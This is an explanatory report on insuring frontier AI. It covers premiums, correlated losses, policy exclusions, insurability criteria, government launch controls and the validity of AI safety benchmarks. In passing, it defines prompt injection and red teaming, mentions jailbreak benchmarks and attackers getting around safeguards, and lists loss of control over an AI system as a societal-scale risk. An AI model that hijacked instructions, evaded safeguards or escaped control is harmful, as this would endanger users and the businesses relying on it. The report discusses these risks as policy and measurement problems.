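# Preconditions for Insuring and Controlling Advanced AI: Evaluation, Incident Reporting, Financial Backstops and Launch Controls

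## The question, and how insurance works

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, either to the company that runs them or to other people. Specialist insurers already sell it in modest amounts for business uses of AI. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are much harder to insure. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same frontier model, and criminals could use the strongest ones to attack computer networks, so a single failure could cost far more than an ordinary business accident. Anyone planning for such a loss has to ask who would pay for it and who could have stopped the model's launch.

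Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026 that, after a catastrophic AI incident, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Lawsuits already strain that capacity, which is the money insurers are willing to put at risk on one kind of loss. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that sum, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full bill (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too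 big*, 2026). (The CSIS paper recommends licensed private bodies for checking AI systems, and was funded by Fathom, which promotes such bodies.) Where insurance runs out, the developer pays from its own funds. If those run out too, the injured people bear the loss unless a government compensates them.

The one recent American case of a government stopping a model began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented. Officials relaxed it at the end of the month and Fable 5 came back, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government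 standoff* (2026). Because the models were already on the market, the order was a recall rather than a launch decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the technical grounds but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

Developers can also choose to delay training or hold back releases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may delay, restrict or withhold a release if its tests show that more testing is needed, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (2026).

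### From uncertain losses to one price

Suppose each of a thousand companies has a 1 percent chance every year of losing $1 million because an AI tool destroys its customer records. Each company's expected annual loss is the probability times the severity, 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. In a typical year, about ten companies lose $1 million and the rest lose nothing. An insurer that covers all thousand can expect claims of around $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely be far from that, and the chance of twenty or more claims in a year is about one in 300.

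The insurer now sets a premium, the price of a policy. It starts from the $10,000 and adds $2,000 for running costs and $1,200 in case its estimate is wrong. It also needs capital, money held in reserve for bad years. At a premium of $14,000 it collects $14 million and spends $2 million on running costs, which leaves $12 million for claims. To survive a year with twenty claims, it needs another $8 million from investors. If they want a 10 percent yearly return, that adds $800 per policy and brings the total to $14,000.

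The right-hand column below keeps the expected loss the same but makes the losses rarer and larger.

| Per policy, per year | 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million | 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Running costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Margin for a wrong estimate | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Return on capital | $800 | about $8,100 |
| Premium | $14,000 | about $21,300 |
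| Capital for all 1,000 policies | $8 million | about $81 million |

In the second case the insurer pays nothing in nine years out of ten and owes $100 million in the tenth. The premium rises by half, only because investors must put up capital to cover the bad year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Cristian Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI: if rare, severe events come to dominate the losses, cover becomes more expensive even where the average loss stays the same, and in the extreme each new policy adds risk faster than it adds premium. The report is a central source on this subject, but some of its contributors have a commercial stake in it. Trout, who led it, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers, brokers or AI developers.

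The price also depends on an accurate estimate of the probability of loss. If the true chance of a loss in the first column is 1.2 percent rather than 1 percent, claims and running costs use up the entire premium. If it is 2 percent, the insurer loses its whole $8 million of capital in an average year. The insurer would probably notice the larger error quickly, because it would see about twenty claims instead of ten. The smaller error would be much harder to detect, because twelve claims could easily occur by chance when ten are expected. Telling a 1 percent risk from a 1.2 percent one would take roughly a decade of records, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout. These calculations also assume that losses are independent, which is false if one faulty model can cause losses for many policyholders at once (accumulation risk).

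Insurers rarely take on a whole loss. The retention is the part the insured company bears before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $500,000, a company that loses $1 million bears the first $100,000, receives $500,000 from the insurer, and bears the remaining $400,000. A large company can buy more policies, each starting where the previous one ends, and the industry calls this stack a tower.

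Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which is layered in the same way. If a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of our insurer's yearly claims between $15 million and $20 million, the insurer needs $3 million of capital for its twenty-claim year instead of $8 million. In return, it gives the reinsurer part of its premiums. The reinsurer then has to find enough unrelated risks to balance this one.

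### What happens when the buyer knows more than the insurer

So far we have treated the 1 percent as fixed for each company. In practice, buyers can change it, and they often know it better than the insurer does.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A cyclist who has insured a bicycle for its full value, for example, may stop using a second lock. A company in the example might let its backups lapse after buying cover, and if that doubled its chance of a loss, the insurer's premium would be based on half the actual chance. A retention helps a little, because the company still pays part of any loss. Insurers can also make backups a condition of the policy, if they can check that the company keeps them.

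Adverse selection occurs when the buyers most likely to have a loss are also the keenest to buy insurance, and the insurer can't tell them apart from the others. For example, a person whose dentist has just warned of two expensive crowns is keener on dental insurance than a person with healthy teeth. Suppose half of the thousand companies are careful, with a 0.5 percent chance of a loss, and half are careless, with a 1.5 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent and the premium is still $14,000. The careful companies have an expected loss of only $5,000, so they may well decide that the insurance is a bad deal and leave. Those that remain have an expected loss of $15,000, which is more than the whole premium. The insurer raises its price, more buyers leave, and the market can shrink to nothing. An insurer able to tell the two groups apart could charge them about $9,000 and $19,000 and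 keep both.

CSIS traces the formal theory to the economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in the 1970s. The theory's main prediction is that cover shrinks or disappears when the insurer cannot verify what the buyer knows. CSIS thinks this is why many insurers now seek to exclude AI losses from their policies. Trout and colleagues give the example of two companies whose voice agents offer customers financial advice. The products look alike from outside, but only one company filters the answers and has people supervising them.

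### The parties, and where the demand comes from

The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in its own products or operations. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline was the deployer, and it had to pay the customer who had relied on the answer. CSIS puts the loss at 812 Canadian dollars. The customer was the injured third party, meaning someone outside the business who suffers the harm. Deployers can also suffer harm themselves, as when a coding tool deletes the company's database, and they may want insurance for both kinds of harm.

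Liability, the legal duty to compensate, creates much of the demand for insurance. A company has no reason to insure against a stranger's injury claim if no court will ever hold it responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But US courts have set few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be. Responsibility is also hard to assign because the developer and the user both shape what a model does.

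This uncertainty directly affects the premium. If an insurer thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 million injury and a 50 percent chance that a court would then hold its policyholder liable, the expected loss is $5,000. A ruling that made liability certain would double the expected loss to $10,000, even though the software had not changed.

In the meantime, companies divide the risk by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS describes other developers' terms as comparable. A deployer that spends $200,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss could therefore recover at most $200,000, unless an exception applies. For example, the big developers promise to cover customers against intellectual-property claims, and Sellers reported that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that some of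 its indemnities (promises to make good another party's losses) have no cap. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so an injured outsider can still sue the developer.

The remaining two parties are the insurer, whose role is described above, and the state, which has several roles. Governments write the liability rules and supervise insurers' solvency. They can compel people to buy insurance, as Massachusetts did for drivers in 1927, or pay for losses themselves. They can also have a model switched off, as happened with an Anthropic model in June.

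### Pricing, sharing and controlling

People who discuss AI insurance often conflate three aims. Pricing a risk means estimating what it will cost, with a margin for error. Sharing it means spreading the cost over enough payers that victims receive compensation and nobody goes bankrupt. Controlling it means changing whether, when or how a developer trains or releases a model, or how others use the model.

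Any of these can happen without the others. An insurer may work out a sound price that no customer will pay. Older business policies that neither name nor exclude AI can spread AI losses across insurers that never charged for them. The June order controlled two models without pricing any risk or compensating anyone.

CSIS does link risk sharing to control, arguing that many businesses, perhaps most, are in effect forbidden to do what they cannot insure. That is plausible for a supplier whose customers ask for proof of insurance before signing. It fits frontier developers badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models while insured for far less than the claims against them. Insurers' refusal to sell them more cover has not, on its own, kept a model off the market.

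### What "precondition" means

A precondition is something that has to be in place before an aim is achievable. Four candidates matter here:

- Validated evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, for which someone has shown that they measure what they claim to measure and predict behaviour in real use.
- Incident reporting is the collection of records of events in which AI systems caused harm, and of near misses, in which they could have caused harm but did not.
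- A financial backstop is an arrangement, usually public, that pays or guarantees losses above what private insurers will cover.
- Launch controls are rules or powers that can delay, condition, limit or stop the release or use of a model.

CSIS's recommendations include an incident database, a federal backstop, licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and a working group on exclusions in insurance policies. None of its recommendations would stop a launch.

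Calling any of these a precondition means that it is necessary, which is a stronger claim than calling it helpful or saying that it is the usual way to meet a need. In fire insurance, for example, an insurer cannot price a policy without some estimate of how often similar houses burn, so the estimate is necessary. A map of fire hydrants is helpful because it makes the price more accurate, but insurers could manage without one. A long record of past fires is the usual source of the estimate, but it is replaceable, because engineers might be able to produce an estimate by burning sample walls in a laboratory.

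Insurers have priced risks before with little record of past losses. According to Trout and colleagues, they were pricing commercial nuclear power with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, on very little data. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The terrorism example shows only that insurers can produce a price. The nuclear case is better evidence because the accuracy of a price can be judged only against later losses, and nuclear power has had decades of operation to compare with.

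Whether something is necessary depends on the aim and the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that, so what holds for a faulty refund chatbot may not hold for an attack on a power grid. For a given aim and range of losses, one clear case in which people achieved the aim without a supposed precondition shows that it was not necessary for risks of that kind.

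## What makes a risk insurable, and where AI falls short

Insurers have a standard checklist for judging unfamiliar risks. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set it out in 1982 in *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Five of the checklist's nine criteria are actuarial, meaning that they concern whether an insurer can predict the losses and survive them. Two concern the market, and two concern law and public policy.

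In October 2025, the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, published an assessment of generative AI against this list. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request, and includes frontier models. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) rated each criterion green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges, or red for a violation "under traditional insurance models". The table marks the three red ratings.

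| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a pattern an insurer can identify | Hard to judge where nobody systematically checks the outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the largest loss | Red: faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Red: misinformation and regulatory fines could make it high |
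| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate, across many similar policies | Little data so far, but enough losses expected in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Buyers do not know far more than the insurer | Red: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the losses, and buyers can afford them | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts small businesses most |
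| Acceptable limits | Insurers offer as much cover as buyers need | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some products unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

All three red ratings are actuarial. CSIS counts five yellows and one green among the other six. (One passage of the CSIS paper lists loss frequency as a failed criterion in place of average loss, but Jia and colleagues name average loss.)

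Jia and colleagues call the ratings inherently subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. A red rating means that an insurer has to do something unusual to sell the cover safely, such as keeping the limit very low or inspecting the customer's system first. Cover rated red can still be available, and the report describes several insurers that already sell it.

The red rating for average loss is the least convincing of the three. Airlines routinely insure large airliners that can cost more than $100 million each, so a high average loss does not by itself prevent insurance. An unknown average is a bigger problem for an insurer, and that is what CSIS takes the rating to mean. Its examples range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, with a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim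 against Google in between. CSIS attributes all four to the same kind of failure, a system that confidently produces false content. But the fraudsters who targeted Arup used a deepfake of its executives, Anthropic's case concerned copyright, and the Google figure is a claim rather than a loss. An insurer would price these risks separately, so the range within each is probably much narrower than CSIS suggests.

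Information asymmetry is better documented. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers often could not tell whether a customer was using AI. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of the failures. It may also be the easiest to reduce, because an insurer can require an audit before selling a policy. Customer audits do much less to reduce the maximum possible loss if the fault lies in a model that thousands of customers share.

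### What buyers say they want

In February 2025, Jia and colleagues also gauged demand with a 22-question online survey of 600 business insurance customers, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets (China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US). Respondents had to have a basic understanding of generative AI, use it in their organisation's operations, have bought or renewed insurance for the organisation within the past three years, and have a say in its insurance decisions.

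More than 90 percent of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more to get it. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, about half chose an increase of 10 to 20 percent, and more than 15 percent would go above that. The increases apply to an organisation's whole insurance bill, so a company willing to pay at least 10 percent more on a bill of $500,000 a year would be offering at least $50,000 extra for this one risk.

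Jia and colleagues themselves call this willingness to pay surprisingly high. Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit a company to paying. The survey also excluded companies that don't use generative AI, so the 90 percent figure does not describe businesses in general. *Insights*, a later article by Eling, Jia and Wang on the same survey, adds that many respondents admitted their organisations did not understand the risks well.

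Among respondents, demand for insurance was higher at companies that used generative AI often and at those that had already suffered a severe failure. Jia and colleagues see possible adverse selection in this pattern, but that depends on what the insurer can observe. Heavy users are good customers if the insurer can see how often they use AI and charge them more for it, whereas customers that conceal past failures are a bigger problem.

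Frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise demand for insurance. Companies seem to want protection mainly against large losses, which insurers are most reluctant to cover.

### One fault, ten thousand claims

Berliner's list has no separate entry for independence, the assumption that one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the list to six criteria and makes independence one of them. Even a small departure from independence has a surprisingly large effect.

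Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance every year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $100 million. The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from that. For a single policy the standard deviation, *s*, is $1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. For *n* policies, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

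n · s² · [1 + (n − 1) · r]

where *r* is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The formula comes from adding up two sets of terms. Each of the *n* policies contributes its own variance, s². Each policy also forms a pair with every other policy, which gives n(n − 1) terms of size r · s². With 10,000 policies there are almost 100 million of these paired terms, so they dominate the total even when *r* is small.

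If *r* is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million. If *r* is 0.05, the bracket equals about 501 and the standard deviation is about $223 million. The expected total is $100 million in both cases.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between companies' losses can make an insurer's portfolio very dangerous. Suppose that in 20 of every 21 years, each company has a 0.5 percent chance of a loss, and the insurer pays about 50 claims. In the remaining year, a defective update to a model they all use raises the chance to 11 percent, and the insurer pays about 1,100 claims. The average is still 100 claims a year, and the correlation is about 0.05. If the losses were independent, an insurer with $130 million available for claims would run short less than once in 500 years. With the shared defect, it would be about $970 million short once every 21 years on average.

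Selling more policies usually makes an insurer's results steadier. If losses are independent, the standard deviation per policy is s/√n, or about $1,000 for 10,000 policies, and it keeps shrinking as the insurer sells more. If losses have a correlation r of 0.05, it can't fall below s√r, about $22,000, which is more than twice the expected loss. The 10,000 policies then spread the risk about as well as twenty independent ones. CSIS writes that such a pool amounts to one large insured, but that would be true only if the correlation were 1.

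Trout and colleagues report that over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three model providers, which limits how far an insurer can spread its policies across customers of different models. Suppose the correlation is 0.05 between customers of the same provider and zero between customers of different ones. With the 10,000 policies split evenly among three providers, the standard deviation of the total is about $129 million. With a hundred providers it would be about $24 million. Even the three-provider figure may be too low, because different providers' models can share weaknesses, such as vulnerability to the same attack.

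The value of 0.05 is an illustration, and the real correlation would depend on the type of loss. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, a bank's chatbot is not much more likely to make a mistake, even if both use the same model, because each company writes its own instructions and connects its own documents. But if an attacker corrupted the model itself, both companies could suffer losses at once. Conventional software has already failed at many companies at once, in the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike.

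Insurers can protect themselves by keeping limits low or by excluding the shared cause. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. That would keep insurers solvent but leave customers without cover for failures they can do little to prevent.

### Silent coverage and exclusions

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry today comes from silent coverage, meaning policies that neither name nor exclude AI. If a doctor relies on an AI tool, misses a tumour and is sued, the malpractice policy may well pay as it would for any other mistake. CSIS cites an estimate from Trout and colleagues that silent coverage accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf). The figure must be rough, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. Insurance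 Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

Silent coverage helps customers only if the insurer agrees that the policy applies. More than 60 percent of the medium and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing policies covered generative AI, but some of them may be wrong. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The ruling did not depend on AI, but it shows that a company can be sued before it learns that its policies don't cover the claims.

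Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Its exclusion of generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to outsiders, took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to adopt it. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

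The approval rate measures how willing regulators are to allow exclusions, and many businesses may not have lost any cover yet. AIG, for instance, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. CSIS notes that nobody has compiled a national picture of which losses businesses can still insure.

The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest AI exclusions, which would bar cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a client sues an architect over a cracked wall and wrongly claims that the architect used a chatbot for the calculations. Liability insurers normally pay for a policyholder's lawyers as well as for damages. Here the insurer could refuse to pay for either, even though no AI was involved. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly, but the architect would have to pay for a second lawsuit to find out.

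CSIS attributes the retreat to litigation, citing data that show the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The base was very small, since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. An estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140 percent in a year, gives a better idea of the scale. That is enough to worry a liability insurer that never charged for the risk, but not nearly enough by itself to threaten the industry.

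### Mapping what is covered

Leung and colleagues tried to find out which AI losses insurers will cover. They listed 55 threats, such as deepfake fraud and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), using evidence current to May 2026. They checked each threat against 26 insurance items: 14 products designed for AI, six older types of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination as expressly covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position. They settled disagreements by discussion, leaning towards the more cautious code.

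The matrix shows that insurers are sorting AI risk by type. Munich Re concentrates on models that underperform or degrade over time, Armilla on false outputs and wider AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. Older policies still provide silent coverage where AI is the tool involved in a familiar kind of loss. Leung and colleagues identify three problems that ordinary insurance handles badly. First, some systems combine private data, untrusted content and a connection to the outside world, which makes them so easy to attack that the owner needs better controls before insurance makes sense. Second, some companies deliberately exaggerate what their AI can do, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing. The third problem is dependence on a few model providers, the only one of the three they consider new.

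Leung and colleagues rely on insurers' public statements because the contracts are generally private. If a product page mentioned hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact), the coders counted it as covered. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound, since the policies could still contain exceptions.

CSIS argues that cover is disappearing, but the older matrix it uses is weak evidence of this. The matrix, which Jia and colleagues adapted from work by the broker Aon, sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of policy, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. Aon's original dates from 2023, before the ISO exclusions existed. Many of the gaps would also exist without AI, because each type of policy covers its own kind of loss. An employment policy, for example, doesn't cover a product recall.

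### How much cover a company can buy

Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks as general insurers pull back. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. AXA XL has added generative AI to some of its cyber policies, but mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models. Most businesses use models that someone else built, and Jia and colleagues note that a business using a service such as ChatGPT may not qualify.

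Low limits make sense for an insurer worried about accumulation. If it sells a hundred policies, each with a $50 million limit, it can owe at most $5 billion, whatever happens to the underlying models. Raising the limit to $1 billion would put $100 billion at risk.

Frontier developers need far more than $50 million of cover. Even the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly bought through Aon is small for a company of its size, since large corporations can insure their property for several billion dollars. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers, and that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover what insurance will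 not.

Anthropic's warning to investors about the insurance industry's capacity is consistent with this. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over an omitted material risk, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about capacity, because Anthropic's insurance had already fallen short in the copyright settlement.

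### Is the worry exaggerated?

Whether AI is insurable seems to depend on the size of the loss, which could range from one that a $25 million policy would cover to a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry. It therefore helps to consider three sizes of loss separately.

An ordinary loss falls on one company or a few and fits within the limits of insurance already on sale, so it is at most about $50 million. A catastrophic loss exceeds those limits, or arrives with thousands of others from the same cause, but the insurance industry could still pay a substantial part of it. Trout and colleagues estimate that private cover for AI catastrophes mostly ends at about $50 billion, which is a reasonable upper boundary for this category. Societal-scale losses are larger still, and Trout and colleagues include among them the collapse of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological or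 nuclear harm, and loss of control over an AI system.

The Geneva Association gave generative AI a single set of ratings, which hides large differences between claims of different sizes. The consultancy Privcore had earlier sorted generative AI harms into four categories by the number, size and correlation of the claims. It concluded that insurers could very probably cover two of the categories, and that only one, harms that cause many large, highly correlated claims, might fail Berliner's criteria.

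In May 2026, insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predicted in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, so businesses are less exposed than talk of a crisis implies. They also note that insurance expressly covering AI has started to appear in small amounts, as cyber insurance did before it grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

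This argument is largely convincing for ordinary losses. Insurers pay AI claims under older policies, and new products have arrived without government help. The insurer CFC, for instance, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. A $200,000 loss from a faulty customer-service tool is well within the limits of available policies, and insurers will see enough such losses to learn from them.

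Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about where the market for ordinary losses will end up, but the argument is weak on timing. Its first part relies on silent coverage, which exclusions are eroding, while new products may take years to grow. Cyber insurance needed about two decades. Exclusions could also speed up that growth, because a company that knows it has no cover has a reason to buy some. But small businesses may lose their existing cover and go without in the meantime. In the Geneva Association's survey, fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms would pay even 10 percent more for AI cover.

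Catastrophic losses are harder to insure. Some are large claims against one company, such as a copyright settlement. Insurers can offer more cover for these claims as they gain confidence, and Trout and colleagues think companies could buy several billion dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. A seller of AI insurance led the group that made this forecast, so it may be optimistic, but Berliner's criteria don't rule it out.

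The main difficulty is losses that hit thousands of policyholders at once. CSIS grants that recent market behaviour gives Abraham and Sharkey some support. But in discussing the insurance industry's comparison of AI with cyber risk, it argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a defect in a shared model could affect every user. This overstates the difference, since the CrowdStrike outage hit many companies at once. Cyber insurance has grown despite some risk of simultaneous losses, which lends support to Abraham and Sharkey's view.

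But a growing market does not guarantee that victims of a shared failure get paid. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, insurers disputed a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. The market may also be too small. If the $16.6 billion is a year's premiums, a single $50 billion loss would use up three years of them, even if insurers paid no other claims. Abraham and Sharkey's precedent therefore supports expecting only partial cover for AI catastrophes, with tight limits and probably some long court cases.

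The precedent fails at the societal scale. Insurers cannot cover a loss that exceeds what the whole industry can pay, however many small policies they sell. Experience also helps them little, because they cannot wait for several such losses before estimating how often they happen. Liability law creates the demand for the insurance that Abraham and Sharkey discuss, but it creates much less demand at this scale. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to insure against damage beyond that amount.

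Insurers' reaction to an AI catastrophe could make the damage worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew AI cover. They compare this with the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. The more businesses relied on AI insurance by then, the more would have to stop using AI or continue without cover.

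## When a test result counts as evidence of risk

An insurer with few past losses to study can test the product instead. A government deciding whether a new model may launch must rely mostly on tests, because a model nobody has used yet has no record of harm. Both can learn more from some kinds of tests than from others.

### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. JailbreakBench, for example, is a set of requests for harmful help, scored by the share of answers that contain specific harmful details.

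A performance evaluation measures how often a particular system fails at its job. For example, a tester might ask an airline's refund chatbot 5,000 typical customer questions and count the wrong answers. This kind of evaluation comes closest to what an insurer of ordinary losses needs, because it gives a failure rate for the product the policy would cover.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out whether a determined opponent could make it fail. Few customers are attackers, so if 10 of 200 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 5 percent of customers will receive a harmful answer.

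A capability test measures the most that a model can do. For example, it might test whether the model can break into a defended network without human help. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because better tools or different instructions might have led to success.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to carry out or require performance evaluations, red teaming and, where applicable, chaos testing. In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break part of a system, such as its connection to a database, and observe how the rest behaves.

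A score can suit one of these purposes and mislead for another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8 percent of its tasks and counted the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score. Counting those answers is right for a performance evaluation, because customers receive them too, but it would be wrong for a capability test, because an attacker who got around the safeguards would have the full model.

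### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives roughly the same result. It has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour in real use. A written driving exam, for example, is reliable if learners who sit it twice get similar marks. It has construct validity if the marks reflect how well learners know the traffic rules. It has predictive validity if learners with higher marks go on to have fewer crashes, which can only be checked by tracking their crashes once they are driving.

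*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives an AI example of a test that is consistent but not valid. The paper compares five safety benchmarks that all draw their lists of harms from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a second model instructed to judge the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every set of prompts with every scorer and ran all 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated 97 percent of the answers to its own prompts unsafe and gave similarly high figures for the other prompts. The other four scorers rated only 12 to 45 percent of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer seems to treat almost any answer as unsafe, so it mostly measures whether a model answers at all.

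Researchers cannot measure safety directly, so they check construct validity by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as an example. Models that do well on one should also do well on the others, and those scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for a different skill. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied a similar check to ten categories of harm, and only four passed. Benchmarks ranked models fairly similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. An insurer worried about privacy claims could therefore get a different ranking from each benchmark.

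Even a valid safety benchmark may predict little about harm, because its score doesn't reflect how often the situation it tests arises in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Suppose a model gets the same benchmark score for fraud and explosives, refusing 95 percent of requests for help with each. If 1 in 100 conversations is about committing fraud and 1 in 100,000 is about making explosives, the model helps with fraud in 1 conversation in 2,000 and with explosives in 1 in 2 million.

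The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one study it cites, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The benchmarks may still be useful, since models with weaker scores might have done worse.

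Two large reviews suggest that these problems are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 53 percent of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, though this could be as slight as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers published up to 2024, most of which concerned capabilities rather than safety. When two experts independently read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

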